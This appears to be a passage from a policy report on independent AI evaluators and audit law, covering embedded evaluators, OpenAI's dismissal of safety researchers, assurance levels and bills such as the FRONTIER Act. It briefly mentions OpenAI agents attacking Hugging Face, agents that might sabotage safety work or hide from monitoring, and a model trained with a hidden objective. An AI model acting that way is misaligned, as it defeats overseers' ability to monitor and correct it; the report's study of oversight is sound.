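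ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the evaluation deal is not exclusive, so Accenture will work for other developers and Anthropic will use other evaluators. This makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but it also means future clients will watch how Accenture treats Anthropic.

Faculty's work could still make Claude safer. Accenture knows how businesses use AI, and it can probably put many more people on a problem than a small non-profit. A standard could accept its tests as technical evidence but require another organisation to judge independently whether the risk is acceptable.

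Experts also told Reuters they are concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned against leaving oversight to a handful of entities. Having more evaluators would reduce that danger, but it would also make it easier for a developer to find a lenient one. Someone other than the developer therefore needs to choose the evaluator, or at least be able to reject the developer's choice.

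### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators also need employees willing to talk to them. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had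 spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had all broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its full statement, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says the breach went beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. It also denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns.

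Both accounts involve contact with an outside safety organisation, but they disagree about whether the researchers broke a rule and whether that was the real reason they were fired. OpenAI's statement did not describe the alleged breach, and the researchers cannot prove OpenAI's motive. Zvi writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, as he expected given the company's record. That record is a reason for suspicion, but it does not establish what happened.

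The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. It did not openly do so. On 22 October METR published a test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, and in November the two organisations signed a further agreement, though a narrower one than METR had proposed. The effect on other employees may last longer. Wang wrote that anyone who works closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". An employee who believes this will be careful with evaluators even if OpenAI's account is true.

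A standard could reduce this problem without settling who was right. It could require developers to specify in writing what staff may share with an approved evaluator, and bar them from disciplining anyone who stays within those limits. This would also protect developers, since a real leak would be much easier to prove.

The case also complicates the usual worry about staff movement, that evaluators will go easy on a company they hope to join. Korbak was at the UK AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo in 2025, when they led a well-known paper on monitoring models' reasoning. At OpenAI, Korbak used his position to help an outside investigation. A long cooling-off period would keep people like him out of the jobs where they can most help evaluators.

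### AEF-1 and the Forum's open letter

The AI Evaluator Forum dates from December 2025. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced a public launch in San Diego, where the new group would release a standard for independent evaluations. Staff from METR and SecureBio helped write the Forum's standard, AEF-1. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), it concerns the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations.

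These subjects belong together because an evaluator that lacks one can make little use of the others. For instance, an evaluator with no financial ties that could test a model only through a chat window could honestly report that it found nothing. Transparency lets readers see how limited its access was. But AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for a test, and an evaluator who works inside a company for months needs more. When Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, it said there were still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

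The Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluators the same day. The letter sets three conditions for independence, which cover ownership, rewards that depend on findings, and other business. Andersen would have met the first and, at least on paper, the second, since its audit fee did not formally depend on a favourable opinion. It would have failed the third, and Accenture appears to fail it too.

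METR seems to meet all three conditions. This benefits METR, which helped to write the Forum's earlier standard, and excluding large consultancies also protects non-profits from competition. The condition on other business is still sound, because the accounting profession learned the need for it through painful experience. A more serious weakness is that the conditions do not cover who chooses the evaluator, whether its staff may later join the developer, or how much free access it receives. A developer could pick the most lenient evaluator that met all three.

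### Assurance levels

Independence makes an evaluator's conclusion more credible, but readers also need to know how much the evaluator could check. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, so that an audit report can state this in a standard way.

Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring would catch an AI agent that tried to sabotage safety work. An AAL-1 auditor would mostly examine one system and rely heavily on information from the company. The auditor could say that the monitoring worked in its tests, provided the company had described the system accurately.

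An auditor at AAL-2 would have more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risk across the whole organisation. It might read internal records and interview staff, and could then say whether the company used the monitoring wherever its agents worked. At AAL-3 the auditor would take even less on trust. It could rule out significant deception, such as a group of agents the company had deliberately hidden, only at AAL-4.

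In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a baseline for all frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They did not think AAL-3 and AAL-4 were technically or organisationally feasible yet, and wanted companies and auditors to begin with pilots.

METR's embedded team at Anthropic now has much of what AAL-2 calls for, including internal access, conversations with staff and a remit covering the company's practices. But even this team has to trust that Anthropic's records are complete. When METR and Redwood investigated OpenAI, they noticed gaps in the data and asked for the rest. A company determined to deceive them might have left no visible gaps.

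A developer could still misuse the levels by advertising a year-old AAL-2 audit. Brundage and colleagues would prevent this by having each report state the assumptions behind its findings, and the findings would lapse automatically once a key assumption stopped being true. Models change so often that many findings might lapse within weeks. That would be inconvenient for developers, but users can learn little about the version they are using from a finding about an old one.

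### How developers describe the same work

In August 2025, the large developers published their own account of third-party assessment through the Frontier Model Forum. It lists three purposes. Confirmation checks the developer's own work, for example by repeating its tests or reviewing its reasoning. Robustness examines the same safety claims with different methods. Supplementation adds expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

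The account describes the limits of these methods. Repeating a test requires almost the same model and the exact original prompts, which outsiders often cannot get. A review of the test's design will not catch mistakes in how the developer ran it. A reviewer who reads about a safeguard learns how the developer meant it to work, which may differ from how it performs under pressure.

| | Frontier Model Forum | Brundage and colleagues |
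|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Complement the developer's internal assessment | Give outsiders justified confidence |
| What outsiders examine | Models and their safeguards | The whole company, including internal use of AI, security and decision-making |
| Risks | Severe ones, such as help with weapons | Misuse, unintended behaviour, security failures and social harms such as addiction |
| Who sets timing and depth | The developer | Standard levels, with extra reviews after major changes or incidents |
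| Independence | Independence of judgement | Also covers money, choice of auditor and staff movement |
| Result | Recommendations that inform the developer's decisions | A standard report, with a full version for the board and a public summary |

Some of these differences arise because the Frontier Model Forum left wider auditing out of its report. The difference over timing and depth is more fundamental. The Forum suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from a dangerous capability threshold, and that testing should increase as the model gets closer. This is a sensible use of scarce evaluators, but the developer decides how close the model is and may underestimate how close it has come.

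Supplementation, in which outsiders provide expertise the developer lacks, should not count as independent evidence. If a developer has no biologists and hires a few to design a test, those biologists are doing the work of its own staff. Somebody else still has to check the test, even though it may be excellent. A developer could use this kind of help to satisfy a standard that requires only "external assessment".

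### Competence

Even a fully independent evaluator may lack the skill to find a problem. Anthropic's criteria for embedded evaluators put expertise first. This includes the ability to recognise how an evaluation can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims (Clubic). The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to have both technical skill in AI and knowledge of the specific danger, so a review of biological tests needs a biologist who also understands language models.

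Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* explains why experience of auditing ordinary software is not enough. A model can give different answers to the same question, so an evaluator cannot test it once and declare it safe. Evaluators also often cannot see how a model reaches its answers, and have to design their methods around the access they get. Few organisations have all the necessary skills, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia. For example, SecureBio could examine biological risk while METR studies loss of control.

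Competence also includes keeping secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within METR. The main aim is to prevent leaks through conversation and computer systems. Limiting who knows what also reduces the damage a dishonest employee could do.

These precautions can make an evaluator less effective. METR's six staff inside Anthropic, for example, cannot ask colleagues outside the team whether an odd result matters. Requiring independence can also reduce competence, because many of the people who understand frontier development best have worked at a frontier company. Barring them for a few years from assessing a former employer would be better than keeping them out of evaluation altogether.

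### Pooled funds, accreditation and qualifications

With a pooled fund, developers would no longer pay their evaluators directly. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into an AI Assessment Fund, because philanthropy is too unpredictable to support the field. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the initial money.

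This would make an evaluator much less dependent on any one developer, but an industry body would be a poor choice to run the fund because developers could still favour evaluators that were easy on all of them. The fund would need a board that the companies did not control, with the power to choose who evaluates whom. Contributions should follow a fixed formula, or a company could threaten to leave after a bad report.

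After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 still let companies pay their own auditors but restricted the relationship. Independent directors now hire a listed company's auditor, and the auditor may not sell the company most kinds of consulting. The partner in charge of the audit must change every five years. Some of these rules could apply to AI evaluators immediately, and the restriction on consulting would affect Accenture most.

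The same law created a board that registers and inspects auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI that could revoke an evaluator's accreditation and would need government approval for its standards. They also propose tiered certificates, with endorsements for specialisms. Inspection has exposed poor work in accounting but hasn't ended it. The American board found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023, though it tends to pick the riskier ones. Nobody has comparable figures for AI evaluators.

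Accreditation could do harm if it came too early, because the established evaluators would probably write the criteria and might require the methods they already use. An accrediting body could reduce this risk by testing whether applicants can find a problem, whatever method they prefer. Researchers at Anthropic ran such an exercise in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth had neither the model's weights nor its training data, so an accreditation test would have to give every applicant the same access.

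Under a system of professional qualifications, individual evaluators would hold licences that they could lose for signing a misleading report, and a junior employee could cite professional rules when refusing to sign. But Andersen's auditors were licensed, and that did not protect Enron's shareholders. AI evaluation does not yet have a stable body of knowledge to examine people on, and a compulsory qualification could exclude a virologist or a hacker whose skills are badly needed for a test. For now, it would be more useful to have named evaluators sign each report and declare their past employers and financial interests.

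## Laws that make evaluators judge a developer's safety plan

The value of an evaluator's report depends on both who signed it and what question the evaluator had to answer. Some recent laws require evaluators to check whether a developer followed its own safety plan. A bill in Congress would also require them to judge whether the plan is good enough, which would give them far more influence over what developers have to do.

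### Following a plan and having a good one

A compliance audit checks whether a developer did what its own framework or a rule requires, while an adequacy judgement assesses whether following the framework would keep risk acceptably low.

Suppose a developer publishes a plan for biological risk. Before each release, the developer will ask the model 200 written questions about making pathogens, with the usual safeguards on, and will release the model if it answers fewer than half correctly. The next model gets 60 right, so the developer releases it. An auditor finds that staff used all 200 questions, tested the version customers received and recorded the correct score, so the developer passes its compliance audit.

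An evaluator judging adequacy would fail the same plan. With safeguards on, a score of 30% may mean only that the model refused most of the questions. An attacker who got past the safeguards would then have a model whose abilities nobody had measured. The plan also gives no reason for setting the limit at half.

Compliance audits are still useful, because a good plan protects nobody if the company ignores it. They are also easier than judging the plan itself, since the auditor can compare the plan with the company's records.

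### When the law requires only "acceptable" risk

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the federal bill that would require evaluators to judge whether a developer's safety plan is adequate. Under its definition, a developer has reduced risk to an acceptable level if the model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", taking into account how likely and how large each is. The definition includes no method for estimating the likelihood or size of either.

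Suppose two evaluators agree that a model will bring $20 billion in benefits over a year and that a successful attack using it would do $1 trillion in damage. One estimates the chance of such an attack at 1 in 1,000, so the expected loss is $1 billion and the developer passes. The other estimates it at 1 in 20, so the expected loss is $50 billion and the developer fails. Both applied the definition correctly, and their results differ only because they gave different estimates of a probability that nobody can measure directly.

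They would also have to decide how to value deaths and whether to count benefits that people could get just as easily from a competitor's model.

Where a law leaves such choices open, the evaluator's working criteria become the standard in practice. A developer that wants to pass will find out which tests its evaluator uses and how large a safety margin it expects, and will write its plan to match. The bill largely provides for this by requiring an organisation that applies for a licence to judge developers to propose its own "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies", which a government official then approves or rejects. Evaluators would shape the rules much more directly this way than by writing comments to NIST, and their influence would be easier to trace if the government published the applications.

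King argues in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, that this flexibility is a strength because capabilities and best practices keep changing. But it also means that two developers with the same plan could get different verdicts from different evaluators. The bill directs the official to write minimum requirements for assessments, which could limit these differences.

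### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who picks the evaluator | What the evaluator judges | Against what | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | The developer | The model | The Code's rules for evaluations | The developer must take the result into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Compliance | The act's requirements for frameworks | The attorney general can seek a penalty for a violation |
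| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants one | Risks of an AI system | Methods the evaluator proposed to the state | Nothing automatic, though a court may consider an audit |
| California AB 1405 | Not specified | Controls needed to comply with state law | State law, using recognised industry standards | Depends on the law behind the audit |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | The developer | Compliance | The developer's own framework | Publication, and possible penalties for breaking the framework |
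| FRONTIER Act, ongoing assessment | The developer, from a licensed group | Adequacy | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Recommendations and, in an emergency, a possible government order |
| White House Accord | The company | In practice, whatever the two sides agree | No shared test | No legal penalty |

As of December 2026, only the EU Code and the White House Accord are in operation. The Illinois and California laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but their main auditing provisions start later. The FRONTIER Act, which is a bill, is the only one of these instruments that would require an outside organisation to judge whether a safety plan is adequate.

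### The EU Code's outside evaluators

The EU Code requires signatories to bring in outside evaluators to test the model, but it does not require those evaluators to judge the safety plan. The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable and explains its reasoning to the AI Office. An evaluator with alarming results cannot block a release, but the European Commission can, because the AI Act allows it to restrict or withdraw a model. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine providers that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

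The duty to get an outside assessment before release was in dispute until the end of the drafting. In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, a statement published by the European think tank Interface, Soder and Oueslati (2025) called it arguably the Code's most contentious measure. They pointed out that EU law already requires independent checks on products such as syringes and boilers, and yearly outside scrutiny of the largest online platforms. They wanted outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search failed to find a qualified assessor.

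The final Code is fairly close to their proposal but adds an exemption for "similarly safe" models. This exemption saves evaluators from repeating work on minor updates. It could also let a developer release a series of models, each similar to the last, until the newest has little in common with the one outsiders tested. The AI Office could prevent this by insisting that developers compare each new model with one that outsiders tested.

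Soder and Oueslati's idea of assessment was also broader than the Code's duty, which covers only tests of the model. They included an independent review of the company's risk management as well. Their statement probably had limited influence on the parts of the Code that match it, since the first draft had already provided for independent testing four months earlier.

### Illinois and the first compulsory audits

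Illinois has gone further than any other US state in requiring audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates had wanted a similar duty in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but neither final law included one.

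The auditor answers a narrow question, which Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, describes as whether the developer has met the act's requirements for AI frameworks. These requirements borrow heavily from California's law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). If they leave the choice of thresholds to the developer, as California's do, the weak biology plan described above could pass in Illinois too. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines catastrophic risk in much the same terms as California's law, but an auditor could not use that definition to decide what likelihood of harm makes a plan inadequate.

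Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is very little for a company that spends billions on AI. The audits may therefore matter more for what the attorney general learns from them than for the fines.

### California's verifiers without a mandate

California's SB 813 began as a much stronger bill. An early version, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Each body would have needed a plan that ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk". If someone sued over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the evidence showed otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, and the certifiers' criteria would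 have helped define reasonable care.

A later version dropped the presumption and created a state commission to write standards. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the commission would have written minimum standards for complying with the law and "advanced safety standards" for systems that went well beyond it. This division was close to the distinction between compliance and adequacy. Amendments of 24 August removed the commission and the instruction to write either set of standards (Business Software Alliance, 2026). The Alliance, which represents software companies including OpenAI and Microsoft, approved of these changes but still opposed the bill.

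The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), keeps the verifiers but doesn't require anyone to use them. By 1 January 2028 a state agency must develop criteria for designating independent verification organisations, private bodies with recognised expertise in assessing AI risks. Organisations applying for designation propose their own benchmarks and methods. They may charge the companies they assess, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

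Evaluators' criteria could still acquire legal force in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard "identified" under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence. The Business Software Alliance objects that the text leaves unclear who identifies a standard or how. It also expects companies to buy audits as protection against lawsuits, which would make a voluntary system nearly compulsory. The law partly addresses this concern about compulsion, since it creates no liability merely for failing to meet a standard. The first objection is stronger, because an evaluator's protocol could become a measure of reasonable conduct without any official having clearly decided that it should.

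The agency must also set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards. Evaluators who want to influence the law's content should probably start with these groups.

Newsom signed AB 1405 at the same time. It regulates auditors but does not itself order any audits. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only auditors on a state register may carry out "covered" audits from 1 January 2029. These are audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can help make a pathogen would probably not count unless it formed part of such an audit.

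The independence rules address several of the problems seen at Enron. An auditor may not review its own work. It also may not take on a client if another business interest would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. Nobody may negotiate for a job with the client during an audit, or audit work they were materially responsible for at the client in the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the law would have barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final version does not. The report must describe any gaps in the auditor's access or evidence. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration and be referred to the attorney general.

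*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, presents SB 813 as the first law of its kind in the country. That claim is doubtful, because Virginia had approved a bill in April on independent verification organisations, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). California's laws may matter most as preparation for later audit requirements. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that they are a first step in building what those requirements will need, and she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

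### The FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the FRONTIER Act. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), they introduced it on 23 July 2026 and it went to two House committees, with no further action recorded by early September. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors would probably have to reintroduce it.

The bill grew out of a June draft that would have had a single kind of licensed verifier check both compliance and adequacy for large developers (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The July bill separates the two tasks and limits adequacy judgements to the largest companies.

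| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Also publish and follow a framework, with a compliance audit every year |
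| Very large | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Also hire a licensed verifier to assess adequacy continuously |

The compliance audit is much like the one in Illinois. The developer chooses the auditor, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied" with its framework, and the developer publishes a redacted version of the report.

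The developer chooses a verifier licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to make the adequacy judgement. The verifier examines the framework, the company's governance and its monitoring, including the risks from models used only internally. It reports at least every six months and sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate changes before officials see it.

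If the verifier finds a weakness, it recommends a remedy. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond, and the verifier then has seven days to give its opinion on whether that response is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the main findings and that opinion to the Under Secretary and publishes a redacted copy of the report. If new evidence later undermines a favourable finding, the verifier has seven days to report that.

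The consequences of failing an assessment are weak. A developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or missing a deadline, but the section on verifiers imposes no general duty to carry out their recommendations. Under the bill, the Under Secretary decides in regulations when correction is mandatory. Unless those regulations are strict, a developer could reply on time that it disagreed and carry on as before.

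Stronger powers would apply only in an emergency. A verifier that finds an "imminent" catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development or use. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, says a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day. But "imminent" means present or impending, so the risk may not qualify if a plan will probably fail when a much stronger model arrives next year, even though a verifier's warning would be most useful that far ahead.

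The bill would also limit state laws on catastrophic-risk transparency and auditing. Its sponsors say they are targeting SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Illinois's audit duty could disappear before the first audit in 2028. The federal compliance audit would replace much of that duty, so trading state rules for federal ones looks reasonable if Congress keeps the adequacy assessment. If Congress weakened the assessment but kept the limits on states, developers would face less scrutiny than with no federal law.

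### The White House Accord

In the Accord of September 2026, six companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The promise is so broad that a narrow test of one model seems to satisfy it as well as a review of the whole safety plan would. For example, none of the four evaluators in OpenAI's November agreements is responsible for judging whether the company's whole framework is adequate.

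The Accord has no legal force, so a company that broke its promise would mainly risk its reputation. Its advantage is speed, since evaluators are already working inside OpenAI, more than a year before Illinois requires its first audit.

### Verifiers that compete to be lenient

In all these arrangements the developer picks its evaluator, or can decide not to have one, so it can still look for a lenient evaluator. Licensing alone would not prevent this, because licensed verifiers that design their own tests could differ in strictness.

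The FRONTIER Act makes it risky for verifiers to be lenient. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turn out not to have adequate safeguards. The verifier can keep its licence only by showing that it reported the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy, which the developer then failed to carry out. This rule may even push verifiers to report every small weakness to protect themselves.

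The threat works only if somebody discovers the bad judgements, and disasters are too rare to reveal them reliably. Suppose a lenient verifier approves five inadequate plans, each with a 2% chance of leading to a visible disaster in a given year. The chance that none of them does is about 90% in the first year (0.98^5) and about 60% over five years.

Repeat assessments are therefore essential. The bill lets the Under Secretary order one at any time to "reproduce or validate" a finding. Doing so regularly, with a different verifier, would expose leniency much sooner than waiting for harm. Lawsuits would put little extra pressure on licensed verifiers, because the bill protects them from almost all claims over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct. Some protection is sensible, since no small non-profit could insure itself against a billion-dollar loss, but it makes the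 government's own checks more important.

### Too few verifiers, and the advantage of size

The Business Software Alliance thinks designated verifiers are premature because methods are still developing. It objects that SB 813 does not set a minimum level of experience for verifiers or require independent validation of their methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) partly supports this view, calling reliable evaluations "notoriously difficult" to construct and finding little agreement about the main risks. A licence could make a verifier's conclusions look more certain than they are.

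Soder and Oueslati reply that new evaluators will not enter the market until they can count on demand, which a legal duty creates. They would combine that duty with accreditation, grants and competitions. Both sides have a point, and the timing of the duty can address much of what concerns each. Illinois allows roughly 18 months between signature and the first audits. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have a year from the date the government first licensed a verifier able to take on a client. That avoids imposing a duty developers could not meet, but licensing one small verifier could begin the year for all of them at once. It would be safer to wait until developers had a real choice of verifiers. The bill calls for an annual report on verifiers' capacity, which would provide the necessary figures.

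Another objection is that audits favour large firms, which can spread the cost over more revenue. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this through its tiers, since a company with $5 billion in revenue can afford a verifier. Soder and Oueslati argue that outside assessment even helps small firms. A start-up that builds a product on a large company's model has little power to demand evidence that the model is safe, and an independent report would provide that evidence.

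Because the tiers are based on spending, a small company that found a cheaper way to train a dangerous model would not need an adequacy assessment. The Under Secretary could not fix this by lowering the spending thresholds, because the bill allows only increases.

Size also matters among auditors. AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its reporting and independence rules if they follow their profession's own standards. This avoids duplication, but it makes compliance easier for accounting firms than for a specialist such as Apollo, even though knowledge of financial controls is poor preparation for judging whether a model is hiding its abilities.

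### A public agency as the reviewer

A government agency could review safety plans itself. It would have no clients to please, and could use classified information about attackers that a private verifier may not have. It would also have a better claim to decide how much catastrophic risk the public should accept. A private evaluator can estimate the chance of a disaster, but it has no democratic mandate to weigh that chance against benefits such as company profits or new drugs.

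Supporters of private verifiers doubt that a government could hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology. Fathom, which says it developed the independent verification model, takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers, so it has no obvious financial reason to prefer private bodies. Political pressure is another risk of government review. NIST has already had to remove subjects from its risk guidance on instructions from higher up in government, and an agency that reviewed every safety plan could receive similar instructions about a favoured company.

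The UK AI Security Institute shows that a public body can attract enough expertise to test leading models. Government would still need such expertise if private verifiers assessed developers. Before licensing a verifier under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary must find that "every element" of the verifier's plan is adequate. Officials would struggle to judge a verifier's method for assessing developers' safety plans if they could not judge those plans themselves.

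The two approaches can be combined, and Soder and Oueslati recommend building up government testing alongside a private market. Private verifiers could do the regular assessments while an agency assigned them to developers, repeated a sample of their work and published the level of risk it considered acceptable. The FRONTIER Act already includes licensing and repeat assessments. Its sponsors could fairly easily add a requirement that an agency assign the verifiers. Agreeing on a public limit for catastrophic risk would be much harder, but without one the verifiers would continue to decide how much risk is acceptable.

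## Whether standards should give priority to existential risk

People have to choose which risks to count before they can set an acceptable level of risk. METR and Apollo specialise in dangers that could end with people losing control of AI, and there is a serious argument that evaluators should use their influence to steer safety standards toward existential risk. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, for example because AI systems take control and people never regain it. It is much narrower than catastrophic risk as California's law defines it.

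The argument has five premises:

1. Advanced AI carries a real chance of existential catastrophe.
2. Standards will neglect that risk unless somebody makes a deliberate effort to include it.
3. Covering it is worth whatever it displaces.
4. Standards change what developers do about it.
5. Evaluators are fit to write that part of a standard.

The conclusion depends on all five claims. Someone could accept the first three and still think that a treaty would achieve more than a standard, or that elected officials should write the rules. But the case for giving existential risk priority depends on the danger being real, neglected and worth the cost of covering it.

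### Is there a real chance of catastrophe?

A "real chance" can be small, as long as it is high enough that a sensible committee would spend time on it.

Supporters of giving priority to existential risk often begin with expert opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. It also cites a May 2023 statement in which leading AI scientists and chief executives called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. These opinions show that the worry extends well beyond a fringe, but they don't measure the risk. Nobody has a track record of predicting extinctions, and some signatories had a commercial interest in making AI sound powerful.

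El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, challenges the reasoning in two 2025 publications, *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He reads both as claiming that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. Both, he says, rely on three successive steps: AI improves itself at an accelerating pace (an intelligence explosion), becomes far more capable than people (superintelligence), and has aims that are fatal to us (lethal misalignment).

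A chain like this is a good reason to doubt that extinction is nearly certain. To use invented figures, if each link had a 90% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole chain would have only about a 73% chance (0.9^3). But the same arithmetic shows that dismissing the danger requires high confidence that the links will fail. A sceptic who gave them chances of 20%, 50% and 10% would still arrive at a 1% chance of extinction. To reach one in a million, the sceptic would have to give each link a chance of just 1%.

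Events since El Louadi wrote in November 2025 have made parts of the chain less hypothetical. They include the acceleration that METR reported at Anthropic and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Neither came close to causing extinction, and METR was unsure how much of the acceleration AI had caused. Still, one would expect such events more often if the chain were sound.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this view entirely in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI's effects to arrive gradually, as those of earlier technologies did. According to oliviahelens's summary in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they advise governments to make reducing uncertainty a main goal and to deal with catastrophic risk through resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and recover. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, drastic measures that assume superintelligence is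 hard to control will make things worse.

*AI is not normal technology* replies that a gradual start does not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. That seems right, since a process can be slow for years and then speed up. Resilience is also a poor answer to extinction, because nobody would be left to recover, though it could stop a smaller disaster from leading to extinction.

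Narayanan and Kapoor's advice supports standards on extreme risk that require measurement, because tests and incident reports reduce uncertainty. It counts mainly against clauses that would halt development on the basis of a theory. As the legal review site Jotwell points out, their argument also doesn't count against laws on present harms such as deepfakes, so anyone they persuade will probably want those laws to come first.

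Some official sceptics accept that catastrophe cannot be ruled out, which is the least the argument requires. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated, but one of its committees accepted that it could not rule out catastrophic risks and noted the lack of early-warning indicators. Evaluators are trying to supply such indicators with their tests. The evidence justifies looking for the danger but is too weak to support a reliable numerical estimate of it.

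### Would standards neglect it?

In 2022 NIST was writing its AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide for organisations that build or use AI. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022), by Anthony Barrett and colleagues, offered draft text on catastrophic risks that NIST could easily insert into the first version. Barrett and colleagues wanted to cover factors that NIST "may otherwise not address", and suggested further topics for later editions.

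They clearly expected neglect. NIST's later guidance on misuse partly supports that expectation, because it left a gap on loss of control despite Apollo's request.

There are also general reasons to expect standards to neglect existential risk. Committees learn from accidents, but they could not learn from an extinction. Consensus procedures favour harms that every member already recognises, and companies have little reason to volunteer for tests of dangers that nobody has asked about. Campos complained in 2025 that companies were "cherry picking" the risks in their frameworks. He said that only some covered persuasion and only some covered hacking, and he could think of only one company, Google DeepMind, that might have covered all the usual categories.

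However, standards for the most advanced models seem to neglect harms other than existential risk. In March 2025 a group of organisations and individual experts, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, Article 19 and the European branch of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), wrote to the European Commission about the EU Code of Practice. Their letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), examined the company frameworks that the Code's chairs had cited as examples to follow. It said that only one set out to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material. Google's and Meta's frameworks left out bias and discrimination, which are among the best-documented harms of AI.

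The drafting history of the EU Code is the best available evidence of which risks drafters neglect, because the drafts show how the list of risks changed.

### How the EU Code's list of risks changed

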